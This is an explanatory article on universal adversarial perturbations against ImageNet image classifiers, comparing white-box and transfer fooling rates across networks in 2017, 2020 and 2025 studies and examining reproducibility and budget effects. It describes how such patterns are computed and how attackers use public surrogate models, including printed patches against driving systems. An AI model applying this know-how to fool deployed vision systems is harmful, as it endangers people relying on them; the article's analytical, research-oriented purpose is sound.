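# Why universal adversarial perturbations fool unseen image classifiers less often

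## Universal perturbations, fooling rates and the networks involved

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single small, fixed pattern of pixel changes that makes an image classifier change its label for most images the pattern is added to. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea and found that a pattern computed on one classifier also works on others, though less often. The average share of changed labels was about 32 percentage points lower on classifiers that weren't used to compute the pattern. This drop is relevant to how similar separately trained classifiers are, and to how much danger UAPs pose to a system whose inner workings the attacker has never seen.

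### Image classifiers and ImageNet

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers in this literature take an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, each between 0 and 255, or 150,528 numbers in total. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for every label. Softmax, the last step, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the label with the highest probability is the prediction. Every possible image is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, which the classifier divides into regions that each have a single label. The surfaces between regions with different labels are called decision boundaries.

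Most experiments on UAPs use the part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that was used for a yearly recognition contest. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe this part in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. It has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, with one true label per image. Some classes are very similar, since 120 of them are dog breeds. Researchers train a classifier on the training images and test it on the validation images.

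### The networks

The classifiers in the main comparisons are all convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input, and each filter produces a map of how strongly each patch matches it. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, so deeper layers respond to larger and more complex patterns. Designs differ in the number of layers, the size of the filters and how the layers connect.

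*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced AlexNet, the oldest of these networks. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Its first filters are large, at 11 by 11 pixels, and move four pixels at a time. CaffeNet is a near-copy from the Berkeley Vision and Learning Center (BVLC). Its makers left out one kind of random variation in the training images (changes of lighting) and swapped the order of two minor operations. The 2017 experiments used CaffeNet and later ones often use AlexNet, but the two are interchangeable for most purposes.

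*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG-16 and VGG-19, which are deeper than earlier networks and use smaller filters. They have 16 and 19 layers of weights, and every filter measures 3 by 3 pixels. Three such layers in a row cover the same patch as one layer of 7-by-7 filters, with fewer weights. VGG-19 is VGG-16 with three more convolutional layers, so the two have similar architectures. VGG-F, which also appears in the 2017 experiments, is a shallower network from the same Oxford group and is more similar to AlexNet than to VGG-16.

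*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers and a more complicated design. Each of its "Inception modules" sends the input through parallel branches with filters of 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 pixels, and through a pooling branch that keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood. The module then joins the results into one output. The network has about a twelfth of AlexNet's parameters.

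ResNet-152 has 152 layers, eight times the depth of the VGG networks. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported that simply stacking more layers made networks worse, even on the training images. To fix this, it introduced shortcut connections, which add a block's input to its output. If a block computes F(x) from its input x, the next block receives F(x) + x, so a block can leave its input nearly unchanged when changing it would not help.

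### One image or all of them

The older kind of adversarial perturbation is made for a single image. The attacker uses the classifier's weights to work out which small changes would move that image across the nearest decision boundary. The resulting pattern usually has little effect on other images, so the attacker must repeat the computation for each one. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, a survey of the field by Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), calls this per-instance generation. A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is computed once, and the attacker then adds the same pattern to each new image.

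However, the single pattern has to be stronger than one tailored to each image. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi et al., 2018) reports that earlier UAPs for ImageNet changed colour values by up to 10, whereas tailored changes of 2 are often enough to do considerable damage.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues defined a universal perturbation by two conditions. Write k(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x, and v for the perturbation. Then:

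- ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ
- P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn at random from natural images

The first condition sets the perturbation budget, ξ. The subscript p specifies how size is measured. With p = ∞, the size of v is its largest single change, so a budget of 10 means that no colour value changes by more than 10. With p = 2, it is the straight-line length of v, for which the 2017 experiments allowed 2,000. An average validation image measures about 250 on the first scale and 50,000 on the second, so either budget is about 4% of the image's size, and the pattern is hard to see.

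The second condition requires v to change the label with probability at least 1 − δ, which means at least four images in five when δ = 0.2. Experimenters can't check all natural images, so they estimate this probability from a finite set, as *BackWeak* (2025) notes when it restates the definition. The condition doesn't involve the image's true label or any other classifier, so a perturbation can meet the definition by working on k alone, whatever its effect on other networks.

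### Computing the pattern

The 2017 algorithm starts with the perturbation v at zero and a set of training images. The main experiments used 10,000 images, or about ten per class.

1. Take the next image and add the current v. If the label already differs from that of the clean image, go on to another image.
2. If the label is still the same, find the smallest extra push that carries the perturbed image across the decision boundary.
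3. Add this push to v.
4. If v now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest pattern inside the budget (the "projection").
5. After a full pass through the images, measure the share whose label v changes. Stop if the share has reached the goal; otherwise make another pass.

With a budget of 10 per colour value, projection clips each entry of v to between −10 and +10. If an entry is +8 and the new push would add 5, it becomes +10. Finding the smallest push exactly is hard, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used an approximate method, DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the classifier as if it were linear near the image.

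Each push is computed for one image, and later pushes and clipping can undo the effect of earlier ones. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the procedure is not guaranteed to converge. It is designed to find a pattern that meets both conditions, not the smallest or best one, and many patterns qualify. Five runs on GoogLeNet, each with the images in a different order, produced five patterns that look alike but point in nearly unrelated directions. Their normalised inner products, which would be 1 for identical directions, did not exceed 0.1.

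Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues were most struck by how well the patterns carried over to new images. With the budget of 10, the share of changed labels was at most 1.9 percentage points lower on the validation images than on the images used to compute the pattern. Even a pattern computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on the validation set. Moving a UAP to a new network lowers the share of changed labels much more than moving it to new images does.

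Later work mostly computes UAPs in another way. Shafahi and colleagues dropped the image-by-image search and set a single objective:

maximise (1/N) Σ loss(xᵢ + v), subject to ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

The loss is the one that ordinary training minimizes. It is close to zero when the classifier gives the right label a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. At each step, the algorithm takes a small random group of images, called a mini-batch, and computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to v. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which changing each entry of v would raise the loss. The algorithm moves v a step in that direction, projects it back into the budget and repeats with the next mini-batch. A common variant uses only the sign of the gradient, so that every entry changes by the same amount. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten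 classes, plain gradient steps cut one network's accuracy from 95.2% to 42.56%, and sign steps cut it to 13.79%.

Because the loss has no upper limit, a few images with enormous losses could dominate the average even if most labels didn't change. Shafahi and colleagues therefore capped the loss of each image, which made the attack more effective against Inception-V3, a successor of GoogLeNet. They also compared their gradient method with the 2017 algorithm, using the same 5,000 images and ten passes for each. On GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1), the 2017 algorithm reduced validation accuracy to 40.7% and the gradient method reduced it to 19.8%. On VGG-16, accuracy fell to 36.0% and 22.5% respectively. The gradient method was also about 13 times faster on average. Some of the difference between old and new fooling rates therefore comes from the strength of the attack.

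Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, say that mini-batch training has since become the common approach. In their formulation, the loss uses the classifier's own prediction for the clean image as the label, so training pushes the perturbation to change that prediction, whether or not it was correct. Their experiments make 20 passes over 10,000 training images in batches of 125, or 80 steps per pass.

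### Counting the fooled images

The source model, which many papers call the surrogate, is the classifier used to compute the perturbation. The target model is the classifier used to test it. The fooling rate is the share of test images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added. It is called the white-box rate if the source and target are the same model, and the transfer rate if the target played no part in making the perturbation. The transfer gap is the mean white-box rate minus the mean transfer rate, in percentage points.

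A fooling rate differs from an error rate, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a classifier labels seven of ten photographs correctly, and an experimenter then adds a UAP to all ten.

| Photographs | Label before | Label after | Changed? | Wrong after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | right | wrong | yes | yes |
| 5 to 7 | right | the same | no | no |
| 8 | wrong | right | yes | no |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | wrong in another way | yes | yes |

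Seven labels have changed, so the fooling rate is 70%. Six labels are now wrong, which raises the error rate from 30% to 60%. Photograph 8 counts towards the fooling rate even though the perturbation corrected its label. For this reason Shafahi and colleagues preferred to report accuracy, and in 2018 they called the fooling rate an uncommon metric. Zhang and colleagues later described it as widely used in work on UAPs.

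The fooling rate has one advantage for comparing networks. Without a perturbation it is zero for every classifier, while error rates start from different levels. Shafahi and colleagues found that AlexNet mislabelled 43.6% of clean validation images and ResNet-152 only 23.2%, so an error rate of 60% under a perturbation would mean a modest effect on AlexNet and a large one on ResNet-152. But the fooling rate ignores how different the new label is from the old one. Szegedy and colleagues give the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog as an example of two ImageNet classes that are hard to tell apart, and a switch between them counts as much as a switch from husky to cash machine.

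The experimenter then adds the same pattern to the same ten photographs and gives them to a second classifier, which had labelled photographs 1 to 4 correctly without the pattern. Its label changes on photographs 1, 2, 8 and 9, so the transfer rate is 40%. With a single pair of models, the transfer gap is 70 minus 40, or 30 points. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), writing about adversarial examples in general, uses a stricter definition that counts only images that both models first labelled correctly and on which the attack succeeded against the source. Here those are photographs 1 to 4, and the second classifier now mislabels 1 and 2, so the rate is 50%. This definition separates whether an attack carries over from how strong it was on the source. The plain transfer rate mixes the two, so a weak perturbation will have a low transfer rate on every target simply because it is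 weak.

### Why the transfer rate matters

Both ways of computing a UAP need the source model's weights, because the smallest push and the gradient are both calculated from them. An attacker who has the target system's weights can work on that system directly, which is called a white-box attack. Attackers often do not have those weights, so they usually compute a pattern on a network whose weights are public, such as one of the two best models that Simonyan and Zisserman released, and hope that it works on the target. The transfer rate measures how often the pattern does.

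Universality makes this kind of attack easier because the attacker doesn't need to choose the images in advance or compute anything during the attack. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a physical example. A person who attaches printed patches to roadside infrastructure may not know which model a passing car runs, so the patch has to work on models its maker never tested.

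Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a pattern from VGG-19 changed more than half the labels on every other network they tried, and concluded that it would probably fool an unknown network too. All six networks in their study were trained on ImageNet. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) takes transferability to cover models that differ in training data as well as in architecture, and someone attacking a private system will usually face both differences.

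## The cross-model matrix in 2017 and in 2025

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one pattern on each of six networks and tested each pattern on all six, which gave 36 fooling rates. They computed each pattern from 10,000 training images, allowed it to change each colour value by at most 10, and measured every rate on the 50,000 validation images. The VGG-19 pattern was one of the two that transferred best, changing more than half the labels on every other network.

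### Reading the 2017 matrix

| Source ↓ / Target → | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | **78.3%** | 73.1% | 63.4% | 55.8% | 56.5% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | **77.8%** | 64.0% | 57.2% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | **93.7%** | 71.8% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 74.0% | **93.3%** | 47.7% | 48.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 46.2% | 43.8% | **78.9%** | 45.5% |
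| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% | **84.0%** |

Each row is a source model and each column is a target model. The entry in the VGG-19 row and the GoogLeNet column is 53.6%, so the pattern from VGG-19 changed GoogLeNet's label on 26,800 of the 50,000 images. The reverse entry, for the pattern from GoogLeNet tested on VGG-19, is only 39.8%. The diagonal entries, in bold, are white-box rates, and the other 30 are transfer rates.

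Each row shows one pattern tested on different targets. Differences along a row partly reflect the targets, since some change their labels more easily than others under almost any pattern. Columns are better for comparing sources because the target stays the same. In the VGG-16 column, for example, VGG-16's own pattern changed 78.3% of labels and the VGG-19 pattern changed 73.5%, while none of the other four changed more than 47.0%.

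Every white-box rate in the matrix is higher than every transfer rate. The lowest white-box rate is 77.8%, for VGG-19, and the highest transfer rate is 74.0%, from CaffeNet to VGG-F. Even the lowest transfer rate, 39.2%, is well above the rate for random noise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that random patterns with a straight-line length of 2,000 changed about 10% of CaffeNet's labels. The comparison is rough because a pattern with every entry at +10 or −10 is almost twice as long, at about 3,900.

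### Calculating the transfer gap

Write rᵢⱼ for the fooling rate of the pattern from network i on network j, and n for the number of networks. The transfer gap is then:

gap = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢᵢ − (1/(n(n − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ rᵢⱼ

The first term is the mean of the diagonal entries and the second is the mean of the other entries. In the 2017 matrix, the six diagonal entries add up to 506.0, for a mean of 84.3%. The other 30 add up to 1,569.9, for a mean of 52.3%. The gap is 32.0 percentage points. On average, a pattern changed about 42,200 labels on its own network and 26,200 on another, so it kept 62% of its effect.

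Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint and Ensured High-probability Transferability*, use a similar name for a different quantity. Their "transferability gap" is the expected difference between the source model's loss on the images used to compute the pattern and the target model's loss on unseen images, so it combines the effect of new images with that of a new network. In the matrix, both white-box and transfer rates come from unseen images, so the 32-point difference is due only to the change of network.

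The formula gives each ordered pair of networks the same weight, so the result depends on which networks the experimenters included, and especially on how many are similar to each other.

### Networks with similar architectures

In the 2017 matrix, VGG-16 and VGG-19 have nearly the same design, as do VGG-F and CaffeNet. CaffeNet is a near-copy of AlexNet, and *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014), which introduced VGG-F under the name CNN-F, describes VGG-F as similar to AlexNet.

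The four transfer rates within these pairs average 73.1%, while the other 26 average 49.1%. Excluding the four related entries would widen the gap for the whole matrix from 32.0 to 35.2 points.

Two networks with similar designs can still have a large gap between their white-box and transfer rates. Perturbations transferred between VGG-F and CaffeNet at a rate of about 73%, but the white-box rates were above 93%, a gap of about 21 points. Perturbations also transferred between VGG-16 and VGG-19 at about 73%, but the white-box rates there were about 78%, so the gap was less than 5 points.

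Related networks also gave similar results when paired with a third network. On each of the other four networks, the fooling rates of the patterns from VGG-F and CaffeNet differed by at most 2.2 points. Any pattern from outside the VGG-16 and VGG-19 pair fooled those two networks at rates within 1.5 points of each other. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), which computed patterns for the same six networks without real images, noted that the patterns for VGG-16 and VGG-19 also look alike and suggested that the networks' similar architectures might be the reason.

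For VGG-F, design mattered more than the laboratory. Its pattern changed 71.8% of the labels of CaffeNet, which comes from Berkeley, but only 42.1% of the labels of VGG-16, which comes from the same Oxford group as VGG-F. The matrix can't separate design from training for VGG-16 and VGG-19. Simonyan and Zisserman produced both, so the two may be similar because the same people trained them.

Later experiments found the same effect for the VGG networks. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) compared several loss functions, using patterns computed from 20,000 images with a budget of 10. With a loss that makes the scores for the perturbed and clean images as different as possible, a pattern from VGG-19 changed 92.5% of VGG-16's labels. It changed 61.1% of labels on ResNet-18, 52.5% on GoogLeNet and 50.2% on DenseNet-121, a network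 in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. The paper attributes the high rate on VGG-16 to the similar architectures of the two VGG networks.

The evidence for ResNets is weaker. In the same experiment, a pattern from ResNet-50 changed 77.1% of labels on ResNet-18, but 80.9% on VGG-16. Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*, trained a second network to produce the patterns and tested them on two VGGs and two ResNets:

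| Source ↓ / Target → | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | **95.7%** | 86.7% | 50.0% | 36.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.8% | **94.0%** | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 76.5% | 72.2% | **90.5%** | 50.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 86.2% | 82.4% | 76.0% | **90.4%** |

There seems to be a family effect among the ResNets when patterns are compared on the same target, down each column. On ResNet-152, the ResNet-18 pattern changed 50.5% of labels, while the VGG patterns changed about 36%. On ResNet-18, the ResNet-152 pattern changed 76.0%, and the VGG patterns changed at most 50.0%. The effect doesn't appear along the rows, where both ResNet patterns changed more labels on VGG-16 than on the other ResNet, but this may be because the VGGs are easier targets.

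This suggests a family effect among ResNets too, although the ResNet-152 pattern may have done well partly because it is strong in general, as it also slightly outperformed the VGG-19 pattern on VGG-16. Some families also contain more similar models than others. VGG-16 and VGG-19 differ by three layers, while ResNet-152 has more than eight times as many layers as ResNet-18.

### Are the perturbations "doubly universal"?

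Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their perturbations "doubly universal", meaning that they work across both images and networks. They used the phrase without qualification in their introduction. They were more careful when discussing the matrix, where they said that the patterns are doubly universal "to some extent" and generalise very well for "some architectures". In the conclusion, they called the perturbations "network-agnostic", again without qualification. *CaptionFool* (2026), which studies attacks on image-captioning systems, still uses "doubly universal" without qualification.

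The results support only the qualified version of the claim, because the fooling rate fell by at most 1.9 points on new images but by an average of 32.0 points on a new network.

If "most images" in the definition of a universal perturbation means more than half, only 13 of the 30 transfers meet the definition. Four of these are between closely related networks, eight are from VGG-16 or VGG-19 to an unrelated network, and one is from ResNet-152 to GoogLeNet, at 50.5%. If "most" means at least 80%, no transfer meets it, but that would be a harsh test, since three of the six white-box rates also fall just short.

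The choice of examples makes transfer look better than it was on average. The paper's text uses VGG-19, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' conference poster illustrates double universality with VGG-16 alone. The five transfer rates for VGG-16 average 62.4%, about 10 points above the mean for the whole matrix. These examples are relevant to security because an attacker can choose a good source. They are less informative about how much two networks have in common, because patterns from GoogLeNet, for example, changed fewer than half the labels on every other network.

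### The 2025 matrix

Eight years later, Zhang and colleagues published a similar matrix for their method, Dynamic Maximin UAP (DM-UAP), which varies the source model's weights as well as the images while it computes the pattern. They used the same budget and numbers of images as in 2017. Their five networks were AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, so the matrix has five white-box rates and 20 transfer rates.

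The white-box rates average 95.9% and the transfer rates average 64.3%, a gap of 31.6 points. The gap in 2017 was almost the same, at 32.0 points, although both averages were about 12 points lower.

The two matrices don't contain the same networks, but there are two ways to make them more comparable. The first is to drop VGG-F from the 2017 matrix and treat CaffeNet as a stand-in for AlexNet:

| | 2017, all six networks | 2017, without VGG-F | 2025, five networks |
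|---|---|---|---|
| Mean white-box rate | 84.3% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Mean transfer rate | 52.3% | 51.2% | 64.3% |
| Transfer gap, in points | 32.0 | 31.3 | 31.6 |
| Transfer rate as a share of white-box rate | 62% | 62% | 67% |

On this comparison the white-box mean rose by 13.4 points and the transfer mean by 13.1 points, so the gap hardly changed.

The second way is to keep only the four networks in both matrices: GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. The gap is then 26.0 points in 2017 and 24.3 in 2025, both smaller than for the full matrices. VGG-F and CaffeNet had the highest white-box rates in the 2017 data, so leaving them out lowers the white-box mean from 84.3% to 79.8%. It also raises the transfer mean from 52.3% to 53.8%. The choice of networks therefore changes the 2017 gap by about 6 points, several times the change from 2017 to 2025 on either comparison.

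DM-UAP improved transfer, but not noticeably more than it improved the white-box rate. Its mean transfer rate of 64.3% is about what VGG-16, the best source in 2017, achieved on its own. Zhang and colleagues also report that DM-UAP raised the average fooling rate by 12.108% over the best earlier method, but that figure is for patterns computed from only 500 images, not for this matrix.

### How much the comparison can show

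A stable gap in percentage points can hide changes, because no fooling rate can exceed 100%. In the 2017 matrix without VGG-F, the average pattern failed on 17.5% of images on its own network and on 48.8% on another. By 2025, with DM-UAP, these shares had fallen to 4.1% and 35.7%. White-box failures therefore fell by about three quarters and transfer failures by only about a quarter, so transfer fell further behind by this measure. However, the ratio of the transfer fooling rate to the white-box rate, shown in the last row of the table, rose slightly, from 62% to 67%.

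The white-box mean is 95.9%, so it can rise by at most 4.1 points. Any method that raises the transfer mean by more than that on the same networks will narrow the gap between the two.

The gap has also been smaller than 32 points. In the matrix of Hashemi and colleagues, the white-box rates average 92.6% and the transfer rates 65.4%, a gap of 27.2 points, though half of their networks were VGGs. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* used the same six networks as the 2017 study and reports means of 69.24% and 45.13%, a gap of 24.1 points. Its perturbations were weaker throughout, so their rates had less room to fall. Their transfer rate was still 65% of their white-box rate, close to the ratios for 2017 and 2025.

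The comparison is also limited because the 2017 and 2025 experiments used different pretrained weights, even for networks with the same name. Two copies of VGG-16 can have the same layers and still differ in how easily a pattern changes their labels. The methods differed too, so the two matrices alone aren't enough to tell whether a higher fooling rate comes from a better method or from more easily fooled networks.

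With 50,000 test images, the standard error of any single rate is at most about 0.2 points. Random variation between patterns is a bigger problem, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report one pattern per network in their matrix, and they found on GoogLeNet that reordering the training images produces a very different pattern. The matrix doesn't show how much the transfer rates would vary between such patterns, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between the gaps of 2017 and 2025 is too small to interpret. The safe conclusion is that both rates rose substantially while the gap stayed at roughly 30 points. Running the 2017 algorithm on the newer copies of the networks would help separate the effect of the method from that of the weights.

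## How far the numbers depend on the test

Alongside their DM-UAP results, Zhang and colleagues report a re-run of the 2017 algorithm, with far lower rates than the original. The pattern computed on ResNet-152 changed 57.4% of that network's labels, compared with 84.0% in 2017, and the pattern computed on VGG-16 changed 31.3% of them, compared with 63.4%. The algorithm, the budget and the number of images were nominally the same. Some of the variation in a cross-model matrix must therefore come from how the experimenters produced it, and so may some of the transfer gap.

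### Re-running the 2017 algorithm

Kühne and Tödtli had the same difficulty earlier, in *Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They recomputed the matrix for five of the six original networks, all but CaffeNet, using 10,000 training images, a budget of 10 and the full validation set. Their patterns looked like the published ones, down to the fine green and magenta lines, but most of their fooling rates were lower, and they called the reproduction unsatisfactory.

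All three experiments include GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. The means below cover only these four networks:

| | 2017 original | 2020 re-run | 2025 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet on itself | 78.9% | 82% | 55.0% |
| VGG-16 on itself | 78.3% | 59% | 75.4% |
| VGG-19 on itself | 77.8% | 54% | 74.8% |
| ResNet-152 on itself | 84.0% | 73% | 57.4% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-152 | 63.4% | 38% | 31.3% |
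| GoogLeNet to VGG-16 | 39.2% | 16% | 49.8% |
| Mean white-box rate | 79.8% | 67% | 65.6% |
| Mean transfer rate | 53.8% | 38% | 43.7% |
| Transfer gap, in points | 26.0 | 29 | 21.9 |

Individual entries are unreliable. The transfer rate from GoogLeNet to VGG-16 is 16% in one re-run and 49.8% in the other, with the original in between. The gap between white-box and transfer rates is steadier, because both rates fell together, but it still varies by about 7 points for the same algorithm on four networks with the same names. DM-UAP's gap of 24.3 points on these networks is within that range, so it doesn't show an improvement on the 2017 result.

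The 2025 re-run allows a comparison on presumably the same copies of the networks, although the paper doesn't say outright who ran the older algorithm. Across the re-run's five networks, the 2017 algorithm has a mean white-box rate of 69.4% and a mean transfer rate of 39.8%, a gap of 29.5 points. DM-UAP raised the mean white-box rate by 26.6 points and the mean transfer rate by 24.5, so the gap grew slightly, to 31.6. DM-UAP is therefore a much bigger improvement than it appears from the published matrices.

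Random variation between patterns is unlikely to explain differences of 20 or 30 points. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) computed each pattern five times and found standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.7 points for the fooling rates in their five-network matrix. Their method, PSP-UAP, works without real images, so these figures are only a rough guide to the spread for the 2017 algorithm. Kühne and Tödtli had too little computing power to estimate that spread.

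Kühne and Tödtli suggest several possible reasons why their fooling rates differ from those in the 2017 paper. The 2017 paper didn't specify which pretrained weights it used, so they used publicly available ones. In that paper, the algorithm stopped when the fooling rate reached a goal, whereas Kühne and Tödtli reported rates after 20 passes, when the results had settled. The third possible reason is a setting that limits how many of the 1,000 classes the algorithm considers when it looks for the nearest decision boundary. Considering more classes generally raised the fooling rate, but considering all of them took too long. They searched for better settings only as far as their computers allowed.

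Kühne and Tödtli's description of the algorithm suggests another possible cause, which they don't discuss. The 2017 algorithm clips each entry separately, but they describe scaling down the whole pattern, which would turn an entry of 15 into 10 and an entry of 6 into 4. If their code does this, their patterns are weaker than the budget permits.

Differences between copies of the networks probably matter too, because the rates didn't fall evenly. In the 2025 re-run, patterns from the other four networks changed an average of 28.4% of ResNet-152's labels, down from 53.7% in 2017 (with CaffeNet standing in for AlexNet). The same average rose from 49.9% to 50.7% on VGG-16 and stayed at about 49.5% on VGG-19. A weaker run of the algorithm should have lowered the rates on every target. In the 2020 re-run, every pattern's rate on GoogLeNet was 3 to 8 points higher than in 2017, although nearly all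 the other rates fell. Kühne and Tödtli suggest that their settings suited GoogLeNet, or that the original run stopped earlier. But patterns computed on other networks also did better on GoogLeNet, which is easier to explain if the 2020 copy was easier to fool.

There is independent evidence that copies of ResNets differ. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared over a hundred attacks under common settings. They note that torchvision, a software library that distributes trained networks, has updated its ResNet weights. The new weights come from training with stronger random changes to the images and make the networks harder to fool. Such an update may account for the low rates on ResNet-152, but this is conjecture because Zhang and colleagues don't name the version they used.

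The copies can't be the whole explanation either. In the same experiments, the mini-batch gradient method of Shafahi and colleagues changed 90.3% of ResNet-152's labels and 86.1% of GoogLeNet's. So both networks were easy to fool with a UAP, but the 2017 algorithm, as run there, failed to find a good one.

Fooling rates quoted from earlier papers can hide how much the results depend on the test. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) takes its white-box rates for older methods from the original papers, and Zhang and colleagues (2025) do the same in their white-box comparison. As a result, the 2025 paper lists the 2017 algorithm's rate on ResNet-152 as 84.0% in one table and 57.4% in another. Both papers also list CaffeNet's 93.3% under AlexNet. Quoting the old rates roughly halves DM-UAP's apparent improvement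 in the white-box mean.

Liu and colleagues' method was easier to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues ran its official code and obtained a mean white-box rate of 95.0%, compared with the 95.9% originally reported.

### The strength of the pattern and the budget

A weak attack can make the gap between white-box and transfer rates look small. When Zhang and colleagues give the 2017 algorithm only 500 images, the mean white-box rate is 27.1% and the mean transfer rate is 19.8%, a gap of about 7 points. The gap is small because the patterns work poorly on all the networks, not because they transfer better. The pattern made from GoogLeNet changes 23.8% of labels on AlexNet but only 15.9% on GoogLeNet itself, roughly half the rate Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found with as few images.

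The gap in percentage points between a pattern's fooling rate on the network it was made for and its rate on unseen networks depends on how strong the pattern is, as well as on how different the networks are. A pattern of size zero changes no labels on any network, and one large enough to drown out the photograph would change nearly all of them on every network. The gap should therefore be close to zero at both extremes and can be large only in between.

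Lee and colleagues measured part of this curve by computing PSP-UAP patterns with budgets of 8, 10 and 16. The results for patterns made on ResNet-50, a ResNet with 50 layers, are as follows:

| Target | Budget 8 | Budget 10 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (white-box) | 66.4% | 77.6% | 94.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 50.9% | 66.1% | 90.5% |
| MobileNet-v3-Large | 54.1% | 70.5% | 90.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 29.0% | 42.3% | 74.2% |
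| Transfer gap, in points | 21.8 | 18.0 | 9.9 |

Between budgets of 10 and 16, the white-box rate rose by 17.3 points out of a possible 22.4, while the rate on Inception-v3, which started much lower, rose by 31.9 points. The gap between the two rates therefore shrank by almost half, even though the networks were the same at every budget.

The other three sources don't all follow this pattern:

| Source | Gap at budget 8 | Gap at budget 10 | Gap at budget 16 |
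|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.8 | 18.0 | 9.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 29.4 | 34.5 | 20.6 |
| MobileNet-v3-Large | 38.9 | 38.6 | 18.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 8.6 |
| Mean of the four | 23.2 | 23.7 | 14.4 |

For Inception-v3, the gap grew with the budget. At a budget of 8, its pattern changed only 52.6% of its own labels, fewer than the 57.1% it changed on MobileNet-v3-Large, so the rate had almost no room to fall in transfer. At 16, the white-box rate was 93.6% and the gap was 8.6 points, as expected from the argument about the two extremes for a source that starts with weak patterns. The average gap barely changed between 8 and 10, and it fell once all four white-box rates were above 93%.

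A white-box rate near 100% does not guarantee a small gap. Wang and colleagues tested attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image, with a budget of 16 and ResNet-50 as the source. On 1,000 images, a simple method that repeats small gradient steps produced error rates of 99.6% on ResNet-50 and only 17.7% on Inception-v3. The best method in the benchmark reached 99.8% and 98.7%. These are not fooling rates of universal patterns, but they show that the gap can be almost any size when the white-box rate is at its ceiling. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the gap narrowed because a larger budget made the patterns work better on the other networks.

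Comparing the budgets needed to reach the same fooling rate avoids the ceiling effect. The ResNet-50 pattern with a budget of 16 changed 74.2% of Inception-v3's labels. By linear interpolation between the measured rates, it would change the same share of ResNet-50's own labels at a budget of about 9.4. Fooling Inception-v3 that often therefore took about 1.7 times the budget. By this measure, the pattern is still substantially less effective on a new network at a budget where the average gap in fooling rates looks small.

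Both the 2017 and the 2025 matrices use a budget of 10, so the budget can't explain why their gaps are similar. The figure of about 32 points applies only to that budget. The same networks would probably show a smaller gap at 16, and experiments with different budgets can't be compared by their gaps alone.

### Shared training images

The networks in both matrices share ImageNet's training images and labels, and the experimenters also computed the patterns from those images. An outside attacker usually has neither the target's training images nor its labels. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 transfer attacks in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* and found that almost all had been tested on models with overlapping training data. They argue that this overlap makes transfer look stronger than it would be in practice.

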